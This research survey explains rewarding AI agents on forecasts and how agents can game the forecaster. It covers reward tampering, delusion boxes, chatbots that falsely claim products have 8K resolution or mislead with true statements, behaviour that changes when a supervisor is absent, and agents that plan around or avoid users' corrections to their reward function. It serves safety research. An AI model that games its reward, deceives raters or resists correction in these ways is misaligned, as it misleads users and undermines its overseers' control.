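# Rewarding AI agents on predicted outcomes, and how agents game the forecaster

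## What it means to reward an agent on a forecast

Forecast-based reward trains an AI agent to maximise a number that comes from a prediction of what its actions will bring about. Usually that number comes from a measurement, such as a sensor reading, a game score or a customer's rating. Agents can learn to corrupt measurements, so several groups of researchers have proposed replacing them with forecasts. The forecaster is whatever supplies the prediction, and may be a learned model, a simulator, a market or a person. The central dispute is whether an agent that can no longer gain by corrupting a sensor will learn to mislead the forecaster instead.

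### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent picks an action, its environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward.

"Add up" needs a definition, because a reward now and a reward much later may not count equally. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard one. The return from step $t$ is

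$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and one that arrives after 17 steps counts for 0.84, so the agent does slightly better by being quick. With $\gamma = 0$ only the present step counts. Murphy calls such an agent myopic, and "myopic optimisation" means training each action on the reward for its own step alone, with no credit from later ones.

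Ordinary reinforcement learning already uses prediction, but forecast-based reward goes further by making the forecast itself the reward. Many ordinary algorithms estimate a value function, the return an agent can expect from a given state, and use it to choose between actions. Training keeps correcting that estimate against the rewards the agent actually receives. If the agent has found a way to corrupt those rewards, training fits the value function to the corrupted rewards.

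### Reward hacking and tampering

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on one of the methods that use an overseer's forecasts, defines reward hacking as scoring highly in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives a simple example. Someone wants a robot to explore and rewards it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and the robot learns to drive in circles. All the robot's sensors work, but the designer specified the wrong reward.

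Tampering is a narrower problem, in which the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between altering the reward function and falsifying its input. As an example of the first, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and a capable agent could use it to write its own score. The paper's example of false input is a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving. An agent can also tamper with a human rater. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal assistant that optimises its user's reported satisfaction and may learn to turn the user into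 someone who gives high ratings.

A better reward function would fix the circling robot's behavior. It would help much less with the car, because the car's reward function may already assign exactly the right reward for being at the destination.

Hacks also differ in how many steps they need. A chatbot that tells a user what the user already believes, true or not, gets its reward in one step. A multi-step hack needs at least two, none of which is enough alone. In a test environment that Farquhar and colleagues built, a grid with movable blocks, the agent is supposed to score with one block, but it can instead obstruct a camera and then score twice. Obstructing the camera is useful only because of what the agent does later. An overseer who looks at each step separately may see nothing wrong with either, so some proposals focus on the credit that earlier steps receive for the results of later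 ones.

### Why immediate signals fail

Ring and Orseau considered the extreme case of tampering by asking what an ideal agent would do with complete control over its own senses. They place a filter between the world and the agent. The filter converts each observation from the world into another, and the agent receives only the converted one. Each action has two parts, an ordinary act in the world and a program for the filter to run. At first the filter passes everything through unchanged. They named this filter the delusion box, and it stands for any mechanism by which an agent can alter its inputs, including the hardware that delivers its reward.

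A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, and in their set-up the reward can be at most 1. So it programs the box to output 1 forever. They also work out how sure of the box it has to be first. Let $p$ be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than $p$. Ignoring it is worth less than $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even granting the agent a perfect reward in every world without a box. The box therefore wins, at the latest, once

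$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

An agent that expects an honest average of 0.5 switches by the time $p$ passes two thirds.

They ran the same argument for three other ideal agents. An agent that pursues a goal it recognises by its observations programs the box to show the goal achieved. An agent that gains utility by predicting its next input correctly uses the box to make its input trivially predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to leave the box mostly alone, because it learns nothing about the world from a stream it programmed itself. No computer could run these idealised agents, and much of the reasoning is informal by the paper's own description. The argument is evidence about what the objectives favour in the limit, but it is weak evidence about how soon a real system would behave this way.

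Putting prediction into the objective did not protect the prediction-seeking agent. A forecast of the agent's future reward readings would not help either, since it would accurately predict the long row of 1s that tampering produces. To be of any use against tampering, a forecast has to be about the world itself rather than the sensor readings.

Another weakness of human ratings is their timing. In *RLHS*, a study of chatbots that advise customers, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that someone who rates advice at the end of a chat is predicting how it will turn out. Such a rating, given before the consequences are known, is called foresight feedback, and the chatbot's own words influence the prediction. In one experiment, they used a language model trained on simulated ratings of this kind. A hundred participants asked it about products, decided whether to buy, and rated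 the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. The average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 on a five-point scale. The average true utility was -0.16, on a scale where buying nothing scores 0, so on average these customers would have done better to buy nothing.

An on-the-spot rating already rewards the agent on a forecast, and the agent is better placed to mislead the rater than any other forecaster.

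### Three places for a forecast

The deliberate proposals put the forecast in one of three places.

A reward function can score predicted states. A world model is a learned forecaster that takes the present state and an action and predicts the next state, $\hat s_{t+1}$. The agent then receives the reward $R(\hat s_{t+1})$. One example is belief-based reward, which depends on the estimate of the world's state made by the agent's own model. Someone still has to write $R$, and it has to be based on a correct interpretation of the model's internal description of the world.

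A judge, either a person or another model, can rate a simulated outcome. The forecaster simulates what happens next, perhaps over many steps (a rollout), and the judge sees the result before giving a rating. In Liang and colleagues' hindsight simulation, for instance, a simulated customer makes a purchase, and the judge learns whether the product was suitable before rating the chatbot. Ratings given after seeing real or simulated consequences are called hindsight feedback. When the consequences are simulated, the judge doesn't have to guess the outcome but relies on the forecaster's guess.

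An overseer can also rate the action directly, by how useful it seems likely to be. The forecast is then part of the overseer's judgement, so there is no separate prediction to inspect. Uesato and colleagues call this kind of rating "approval" and distinguish it from ordinary reward because it already accounts for an action's long-term consequences. If the rating does account for them, training can be myopic. Farquhar and colleagues mention prediction markets and entire research projects as possible sources of the rating, so it need not be one person's quick judgement.

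In each of these designs, the agent can earn its reward without anyone measuring what its action did. Blocking a camera doesn't increase the reward by changing what the camera records, but it can still increase the reward if the forecaster wrongly predicts that blocking the camera will lead to good results. With a world model, the typical failure is model exploitation, in which a policy does well in the model because of the model's errors but does badly in reality. With a human overseer, the equivalent failure is that the agent persuades the overseer to expect good results.

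### An illustration: the shopper and the missing feature

The probabilities in the following example are invented. The utilities follow the scale that Liang and colleagues used: 0 for buying nothing, -1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase at the best price.

A shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, but the shop has none. The chatbot has this information and the shopper doesn't. An honest reply leads to no purchase and a utility of 0. A false reply leads to a bad purchase and a utility of -1, but the shopper immediately gives a top rating because they think the search is over. If that rating is the reward, the false reply gets a much higher reward than the honest one. In the experiments, a model trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

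Now suppose the reward comes from a forecaster. With probability $q$ it detects that the feature is missing and predicts a utility of -1. Otherwise it accepts the chatbot's claim and predicts +1. The expected score of the lie is

$$q(-1) + (1-q)(+1) = 1 - 2q.$$

The honest reply scores 0, so lying pays whenever $q$ is below 1/2.

| Source of the reward | $q$ | Score of the lie | Score of honesty |
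|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived shopper, on the spot | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Forecaster, after persuasive wording | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Forecaster at the break-even point | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecaster, after plain wording | 0.9 | -0.8 | 0 |
| The real outcome | 1 | -1 | 0 |

With $q$ at 0.9, the forecaster is wrong one time in ten and overrates the lie by 0.2. The lie still scores well below zero, so training still teaches the chatbot to be honest. A forecaster can therefore be useful without being perfect, but problems start if $q$ depends on how the chatbot phrases things. Wording that lowers $q$ from 0.9 to 0.4 raises the lie's score from -0.8 to +0.2, and training will then favour that wording, although the shopper's real loss has not changed.

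This makes average accuracy a poor guide. Suppose there are a hundred ways to phrase the lie, and ninety-nine leave $q$ at 0.9 while one lowers it to 0.4. Tested on all hundred, the forecaster catches the missing feature 89.5% of the time, nearly as often as before. But an agent that searches for the highest-scoring reply needs to find only the one exception, so what matters is the lowest $q$ it can find.

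The break-even point also depends on how much the honest reply earns. If it led to a purchase worth 0.5, the lie would earn more only with $q$ below 0.25. Here nothing in the shop is suitable, so the honest reply earns 0 and the forecaster has to be right more often than not to deter the lie.

Much of the disagreement over forecast-based reward is about what could hold $q$ steady. A designer might hide the agent's words from the forecaster, make the forecaster much more capable than the agent, or limit how hard the agent can search.

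### How to read a causal influence diagram

Several papers in this field use causal influence diagrams to argue about which things an agent could benefit from influencing. These diagrams consist of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Square nodes are the agent's decisions. Round nodes, called chance nodes, are other facts about the world, such as a user's opinion or the position of a block. Diamonds, called utility nodes, are the quantities the agent maximises. A solid arrow means that one thing can causally affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the value of the node the arrow starts from when it decides.

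Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive for a node X if, under every optimal policy, it could change its expected utility by choosing its decision's effect on X separately from the decision's other effects. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The path is necessary because without it, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the agent's utility.

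Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks:

posts → user's opinions → clicks

The system's posts can change users' opinions, which affect the clicks it is rewarded for. It may therefore have an incentive to manipulate those opinions, perhaps by making users more emotional and so easier to predict. The suggested fix is to reward the system for the clicks a post is predicted to get, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Changes in the user's opinions then no longer affect the reward, so the incentive to cause them disappears. This requires the model to predict the clicks of the original user. If its training data come from people whom earlier posts have already influenced, its predictions will reflect that influence.

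Two cautions apply to any argument of this form. First, as Everitt and colleagues point out in their work on tampering, a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't establish that one exists, because an arrow marks only a possible influence, which may have no effect under the actual probabilities. Second, an agent may change something it has no incentive to control. If the posts with the highest predicted clicks happen to be inflammatory, the repaired recommender will still inflame its users as a side effect.

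Drawn this way, the shopper's on-the-spot rating gives reply → shopper's belief → rating. Replacing the rating with a forecaster that reads the conversation gives reply → forecast → reward, so the forecast takes the place of the shopper's belief. No design can remove this second path, because the agent could learn nothing from a reward that its decision cannot affect. Farquhar and colleagues accept that under their own method, the agent still has an incentive to make a human rater think that an action will turn out well.

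The diagram is the same whether $q$ is 0.9 or 0.4, because its arrows have no magnitudes. Everitt and colleagues note that their criteria cannot compare the strength of different incentives. Experiments and other kinds of theory are needed to determine how far an agent can push the forecast away from the truth and how much it loses by doing so.

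## Scoring the states that the agent's own model predicts

An agent with a world model can make its own forecasts. Before acting, it predicts the states each plan would lead to, scores those states with its current reward function, and follows the plan with the highest total score.

One argument for this design is that it discourages an agent from overwriting its reward function. An ordinary agent predicts the rewards it will receive, so it rates such a plan highly because every reward after the overwrite will be at the maximum. The model-based agent instead predicts states and scores them with its present reward function. It gives the plan a poor score because it predicts that the reward code will change but the task will be no further along. The changed function can't improve that score, because the agent never uses it to judge the plan.

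In their work on tampering, Everitt and colleagues compare this approach with isolating or encrypting the reward process. They don't expect such barriers to hold indefinitely, since a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. If the agent has no reason to tamper, its designers don't have to keep their defences ahead of its abilities.

### From Gödel machines to observation-utility agents

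*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003, 2007) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that defines its goal. It makes a rewrite only after its proof searcher finds a proof that the rewrite would yield more utility than leaving the code alone. The proof has to show a gain under the current utility function, so the program can't switch to a bogus one that gives huge rewards.

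This protects the definition of utility but not the data that go into it. Schmidhuber's typical utility function is the expected sum of future reward inputs. He accepts that in an environment where repeating one action stimulates a "pleasure centre", the machine may delete most of its software, including its proof searcher, to repeat the action faster.

Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that the agent itself should apply a utility function to its predicted history of actions and observations, rather than predict a reward signal. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it acts on, describes how an advanced reinforcement-learning agent works against each new safeguard on its reward signal, a problem that Dewey's change removes.

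An agent can learn its utility function instead of having it fixed in advance. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) summarises a proposal in which the agent keeps a pool of candidate utility functions and weights them by the behaviour it observes. But learning brings back some of the danger. *Embedded Agency* suggests that an agent that learns what people want might drug them to make their wishes easier to satisfy.

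### Changing one subscript

Everitt and colleagues call the general principle current-reward-function optimisation. Let $S_t$ be the state at step $t$, and let $\Theta_t$ be the settings of the reward function installed at that step. At step $k$, an ordinary agent chooses its plan to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

where $m$ is the last step. A current-function agent maximises the expected value of

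$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

The only difference is the subscript on $\Theta$. In practice the agent repeats four operations:

1. Read the present settings, $\Theta_k$.
2. Use the world model to predict the states that each candidate plan would produce.
3. Score every predicted state with $\Theta_k$, and add up the scores.
4. Take the first action of the best plan, then start again with whatever settings are installed at the next step.

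The agent can't gain by tampering with $\Theta_k$ either, because that setting was already in place before it chose its action.

Their running example is a grid in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

$$\Theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in the goal}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in the goal}).$$

Each setting is either +1 or -1, and the agent can flip it by stepping on a particular tile. The designer wants diamonds, but the settings wrongly start at +1 for rocks and -1 for diamonds. If the agent crosses the user's tile, the user corrects both settings.

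The grid holds one diamond and two rocks. Assuming the agent can deliver all of them, the two objectives give three possible plans the following values, in reward per step once the deliveries are complete.

| Plan | Ordinary objective | Current-function objective |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the diamond setting, deliver everything | 3 | 1 |
| Leave the settings alone, deliver both rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Visit the user, deliver only the diamond | 1 | -1 |

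The ordinary agent tampers. The current-function agent has no use for the diamond tile, but it ranks the plan that its designer wants last.

### Planning around a correction, or ignoring it

Whether the agent acts on that last ranking depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour. A current-function agent can undo its own earlier actions, which Everitt and colleagues call time-inconsistency. For example, it may push rocks into the goal area, receive a correction, and then spend the next few steps taking them out again.

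A "TI-considering" agent works backwards from the final step, calculating what it would do later under each reward function it might have by then. It therefore predicts that meeting the user would make it collect diamonds, which its present function penalises. In the gridworld, it walks around the user, leaves the settings alone and gathers rocks. The paper's Claim 2 is that the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it.

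A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as though its current reward function will govern all its later actions. It expects to keep collecting rocks after meeting the user, so it has no reason to avoid the meeting. It takes the direct route to the objects, which crosses the user's tile. The user corrects the settings, and the agent then gathers diamonds. The design depends on the agent wrongly predicting its own behavior. Claim 3 is that this agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function.

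An agent that plans around changes to its reward function protects a good one from accidents, but it also keeps its designers from correcting a bad one. An agent that ignores changes lets corrections through, but it has no reason to avoid a parameter tile on its route. The training algorithm may determine by default which of these the agent does. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions it actually takes, plan around changes. Q-learning, which assumes the best available action at every later step, may ignore them.

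Hibbard proved a result close to Claim 2. A self-modifying agent never replaces its utility function if it discounts the future at a constant rate, changes itself only for a strict gain, and lives in an environment that can't read or write its program. The proof works for any utility function, including a mistaken one.

Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that anticipate corrections without resisting them. A direct learner treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's input as evidence about it. In the gridworld, it goes straight to the user if it trusts the user. A counterfactual learner maximises the reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there.

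Under similar assumptions, either learner's only reason to influence the user's input is to make it more informative (Claims 4 and 5). That can still go badly, for example if the agent forcefully interrogates the user. The direct learner also relies on its designer to specify how the user's input relates to what the user wants. It can't learn this relationship from data because it never observes the intended reward. If the specification is wrong, the learner may dismiss a valid correction.

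### Three assumptions

Claim 2 needs three assumptions about the reward function, and Claim 3 needs two of them.

The function has to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties can inspect it, the agent may gain by rewriting it to convince them that it will cooperate, because their response would change the states that the current function scores.

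The reward function must also be uninformative about state transitions, meaning that once the agent knows the present state and its action, knowing the reward settings doesn't help it predict what happens next. This assumption fails if the user's reaction to an altered function would reveal something useful about the environment. A TI-considering agent might then alter the function as an experiment. A TI-ignoring agent does not need this assumption, because it plans as though it will never see the later settings.

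Finally, the function has to be state-based, meaning that the score for a step must depend on the state at that step and not on the reward function installed by then. Suppose a designer who wants a well-motivated robot adds a bonus for every step on which the robot's reward function gives reward for diamonds. The current function then gives a higher score for having such a function in the future, so the robot has a direct reason to install one.

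Everitt and colleagues expect many real settings to satisfy these assumptions only in part, and recommend judging each case separately.

### Scoring beliefs instead of observations

So far the reward function has had access to the true state of the world. Usually it has only observations, which the agent can falsify. In a second version of the gridworld, the agent sees just four tiles, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. It can stick a picture of a diamond over part of its view by stepping on a special tile. It covers all four tiles of its view with pictures, walks to the goal area and collects the maximum reward. Holding the reward function fixed doesn't prevent this, because the agent falsifies the function's input.

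A reward function that depends on the agent's entire history could prevent this. In the example, it would reward the agent only for moving one step up, then one step right, and then standing still. But a designer who could write that function could program the agent directly.

Hibbard's solution is to score what the agent believes about the world. The agent first learns a model $q$, the most probable explanation of everything it has done and observed. The model has hidden states $z$, which represent things the agent can't see directly. The utility of a history $h$ is an average over those hidden states:

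$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

An agent rewarded on the states its own model predicts gains nothing by showing itself a false picture. Suppose it puts the probability of a diamond in the goal area at 0.2, then covers its lens with a picture of a diamond. Its history includes covering the lens, so its model predicts the same view whether or not the diamond is there. The view is therefore no evidence either way, and the probability stays at 0.2, as does a reward based on it. A reward based on the observation would rise to 1.

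An agent can also lower its score by blinding itself. In one of Hibbard's two examples, a variable is either true or false, keeps its value for four steps, and then takes a new value at random. The agent scores 1 whenever its action matches the variable's next value. If it watches the variable, it's right on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it switches on a delusion box, which lets it choose what it sees, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5.

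Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove the general case. In a deterministic world, for instance, an agent with an accurate model would lose nothing by cutting off its own observations, because it no longer needs them.

The designer also has to define the utility function before the agent has learned the model that the function refers to. Hibbard suggests writing a description that the agent later matches to something in its model. To value John Smith's health, the agent would have to find both John Smith and his health among the model's variables. It might find no match, or several.

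Two models can also record the same belief differently. Everitt and colleagues give the example of 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2, which one model might store as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched models, the same reward function would start to encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed.

This leads to two more claims, both assuming a fixed reward function and a private predictive model. Claim 8 is that a TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. This could give it a reason to resist training that would improve its predictions. Claim 9 is that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the model, provided it also plans without using later versions of the model as information about the world.

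### Beliefs that the reward function misreads

Even if the agent leaves its model alone, the reward function may decode the model's contents incorrectly. Everitt and colleagues concede that the agent may then be able to game the function by entering belief states that trigger these errors. Suppose the function decodes a certain pattern as "diamond in the goal area", but the same pattern appears when the agent believes that a shiny rock is there. The agent will collect shiny rocks, even though its beliefs are accurate and it hasn't tampered with anything.

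They reply that if an agent has no reason to alter its model, the relationship between the world and the agent's belief states stays stable, so those states can be interpreted at least in principle. This is only modestly reassuring, because a stable relationship can still be hard to interpret, and a planner that searches for the highest-scoring belief state will favour any that the function scores too highly.

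The model may also lack the information the reward function needs. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to track progress on a task only if later observations might reveal that progress. Even when the model contains the relevant fact, the reward function may not read the part that holds it. These problems can arise even when the model's beliefs are correct, and a planner can also exploit errors in the model.

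One response is to look for misreadings before the agent acts. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for this called ReQueST, which first trains a world model on recorded behaviour. An optimiser then uses the model to generate imaginary trajectories, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A group of neural networks learns to predict the labels. The cycle repeats until the person is satisfied with the predictions, and an agent uses the learned reward function in the real environment only after that.

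The optimiser looks for trajectories on which the networks disagree, trajectories they score very high or very low, and trajectories unlike any that the person has already labelled. The high-scoring ones can expose reward hacking, because they show the person what the agent would be drawn to do. To keep a trajectory $\tau$ believable, the optimiser maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ measures how well the trajectory serves the current search and $p$ is its probability under the model. With $\lambda$ at zero, the results can be incomprehensible to the person. With $\lambda$ too high, the optimiser can't reach unusual situations.

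In a two-dimensional navigation task, the learned function recognised every unsafe state and the agent never entered one. The comparison methods did not learn about any unsafe states, and their agents had a failure rate of 75%. Reddy and colleagues used simulated users, so the result does not show how well people judge imagined behaviour.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) tested the approach with real people in a three-dimensional environment. The approach needed 160 person-hours of safe exploration and 10 person-hours of reward feedback. In both studies, the labels can correct the reward function but not the world model, because people rate whatever states the model predicts.

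### Modification-Considering Value Learning

Current-function optimisation remained mostly theoretical until Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built a version for standard deep reinforcement learning in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. Their method treats each new transition (a state, an action, the reward received and the next state) as a proposed change to the agent.

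If the reward is close to what the agent's learned reward model predicts, the method accepts the transition without further checks. Otherwise it trains two copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one with the new transition and one without it. It then plays out both policies from the same starting states and scores them with the agent's current estimate of return:

$$\hat G=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t R_\psi(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n,a_n).$$

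Here $R_\psi$ is the learned reward model and $Q_\theta$ is the estimated value of everything after step $n$. The agent learns from the transition only if the copy that used it scores at least as well as the other copy. Otherwise, the method discards the transition and resets the environment.

Their version of rocks and diamonds includes a switch. Each diamond in the goal area earns 1 per step and each rock earns -1, but pressing the switch makes a rock appear to earn 10. A copy trained on that inflated reward learns to collect rocks. Rocks still earn a negative reward under the current reward model, so the copy scores badly and the method rejects the transition.

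Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten training runs on each. One robot arm could earn a spurious 50 points by staying in a small region for 15 steps. Ordinary learners hacked the rewards, while the new method performed about as well on all seven tasks as an "oracle" trained on the true reward.

A simpler method did nearly as well. It freezes the reward model after an initial period of training, then trains the policy on the frozen model and accepts every transition. It matched the oracle on five of the seven tasks, so most of the benefit on those tasks came from having a good reward model and leaving it unchanged.

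The frozen model did much worse in Absent Supervisor, a gridworld with a shortcut that lowers the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present. Nine of the ten runs ended below the worst oracle run. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model, and its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed.

The full method comes with a guarantee. If the estimated return is within $\epsilon$ of the true return for both copies, the method rejects any transition that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$. It also never rejects one that would raise it by more than $2\epsilon$. When the method plays out policies with the true dynamics and averages over enough runs,

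$$\epsilon\le\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R+\gamma^n\epsilon_Q,$$

where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_Q$ are the largest errors in the reward model and the value estimate. With the usual gridworld settings, $\gamma=0.95$ and $n=30$, the reward model's error counts 15.7 times. On a reward scale from -1 to 1, an error of 0.05 would allow an undetected loss of about 1.6, out of a maximum return of 20, even with a perfect value estimate. Opryshko and colleagues expect the real margin to be smaller, because both copies share the same estimator and many of its errors cancel.

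The method also needs some initial data without hacks. With no such data, it did no better than an ordinary learner. In the simplest gridworld, 300 steps of initial training were enough for every run to avoid the hack. Random movement supplied suitable data for the robots. For the gridworlds, the researchers built versions of each environment where hacking was impossible, which a designer can do only for a hack they have already thought of.

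The method also depends on the world model. The main experiments compared the copies using the environment's true dynamics, and the researchers tried a learned model in only one gridworld, where it worked. In another gridworld, a bucket makes every tomato look watered, and the method prevented hacking only when the researchers supplied a model that tracked the tomatoes' true condition. The method made training on the robot tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

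If the reward model has already learned to value a hack, the method will not block it. Opryshko and colleagues also warn that a poor initial estimate can entrench bad preferences. The method could then reject the experience that would correct the estimate, much as the TI-considering agent avoids the user who would correct its reward function.

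## Showing judges a simulated outcome before they rate

It is hard to write a reward function that scores the predicted outcomes of advice, because whether an outcome is good depends on who asked and what they do next. Developers usually rely on people's judgement instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of conversations, and developers train a reward model to predict which one they will prefer, then train the chatbot to score well on that model. According to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), alignment methods still rely heavily on real-time judgements of single responses.

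Liang and colleagues keep the judges but show them a simulated outcome before they rate. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS).

### Why a rating is a forecast

Liang and colleagues expect training on foresight feedback to favour replies that make people too optimistic, because a chatbot's words can influence that feedback. People who act on this optimism can end up worse off, even though the optimism itself may be harmless.

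Other research also suggests that raters look ahead. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes how a rater may prefer a quick path that only a capable agent could follow safely, because they wrongly expect the agent to behave optimally after training. The paper's human study found that beliefs about an agent's abilities affect people's preferences. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people often prefer unfinished behaviour because they imagine it ending well.

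A chatbot can also create the optimism. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots from the RLHS experiments before and after training on immediate ratings. In each scenario, a customer wanted a particular feature, and the researchers varied what the chatbot knew about the cheapest product. When the product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8b, a small language model from Meta, claimed the product had the feature 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the chatbot had no information about the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

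The researchers also estimated what the model "believed" by asking it multiple-choice questions and recording the probability it gave each answer. They concluded that training had mostly weakened the link between the model's beliefs and its claims, rather than making the beliefs less accurate. The most harmful behavior after training was paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements.

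Human feedback doesn't always have this effect. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared instruction-tuned models, whose tuning included RLHF, with their untuned versions. In a housing task, where deception could help the model succeed, the tuned versions of two Llama models were 32% and 235% more deceptive. In cooperative tasks, tuning reduced deception by as much as 70% for nutrition and 24% for charity. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of immediate ratings, but they fit the view that the problem arises when misleading people helps the model succeed.

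### Whose belief the expectation uses

Liang and colleagues divide time into a conversation, which ends at step $k$, and the $N$ steps after it, in which the user acts. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at step $t$, and let $r_t$ be the reward at that step, which depends on the state, the user's action and the user's preferences. The hindsight value of one particular course of events, $\tau$, is the discounted total of its rewards:

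$$U(\tau)=\gamma^k r_k+\gamma^{k+1}r_{k+1}+\dots+\gamma^{k+N}r_{k+N}.$$

The conversation leaves the user in an internal state $z_k^H$, which includes their beliefs and may include their mood. Write $EU(s_k,z_k^H)$ for the average hindsight value when the world is in state $s_k$ and the user acts from internal state $z_k^H$. The user's foresight value is

$$\overrightarrow{V}=\mathbb{E}_{s_k\sim b^H(\cdot\mid z_k^H)}\big[EU(s_k,z_k^H)\big],$$

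and the expected hindsight value is

$$\overleftarrow{V}=\mathbb{E}_{s_k\sim P^W(\cdot\mid z_k^W)}\big[EU(s_k,z_k^H)\big].$$

The foresight value averages over the user's beliefs about the world, $b^H$. The hindsight value averages over the world model's predictions, $P^W$, which depend on its internal state, $z_k^W$. Both formulas keep $z_k^H$ inside the brackets because the user's beliefs still determine what the user does.

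Suppose a chatbot falsely says that a television has 8K resolution. The lie changes $b^H$ and so raises the foresight value directly. It can also persuade the customer to buy the television, but it can't mislead the world model about the resolution if the world model never receives the conversation. When the world model is a language model, the designer can leave the conversation out of its prompt. In the earlier shopper example, this would stop persuasive wording from lowering $q$, the forecaster's chance of detecting the missing feature.

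### How far ahead the judge needs to see

The paper's theorem compares $N$ steps of hindsight with unlimited hindsight. It assumes that rewards lie between a minimum $\underline r$ and a maximum $\bar r$, that the discount factor is below 1, and that the judge is "Boltzmann-rational". Such a judge usually prefers the better of two outcomes, and does so more reliably as the difference between them grows. If the true returns of outcomes A and B are $R_A$ and $R_B$, the probability that the judge prefers A lies in the range

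$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[R_A-R_B\pm\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\beta$ measures how reliably the judge picks the better outcome.

The term after $\pm$ is the largest effect that events beyond the judge's view could have. With $\gamma=0.95$ and rewards between 0 and 1, it is 19 when $N=0$, the case Liang and colleagues treat as ordinary RLHF. It falls to about 1.5 at 50 steps and 0.11 at 100.

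This result covers only the error from stopping the simulation too early. It has no term for wrong predictions by the world model, so a long but inaccurate simulation could meet the theorem's conditions on the horizon and still mislead the judge. The case for using an imperfect world model depends on the separation between the two beliefs and on the experiments.

### The training procedure

In the shopping task, a customer can choose from three products, but only the chatbot has information about their features. One round of RLHS works as follows:

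1. The chatbot answers the customer's questions.
2. A simulated customer decides which product to buy, or buys nothing.
3. The world model produces the result, such as whether the product has the feature the customer required.
4. The judge considers the conversation and the result, and compares the service with that of a second store.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of service the judge preferred.

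A larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the customer, made the purchase decision and acted as the judge. It reasoned in writing before deciding, and the researchers took the option it gave the highest probability as its decision.

Liang and colleagues tried two main training algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a reward model on the judge's preferences and then trains the chatbot on new replies that the reward model scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on a fixed set of comparisons.

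The judge may receive all the information about the outcome (oracle hindsight) or only some of it (partial hindsight). Partial hindsight is like that of a real shopper, who learns about the product they bought but not about the ones they didn't buy.

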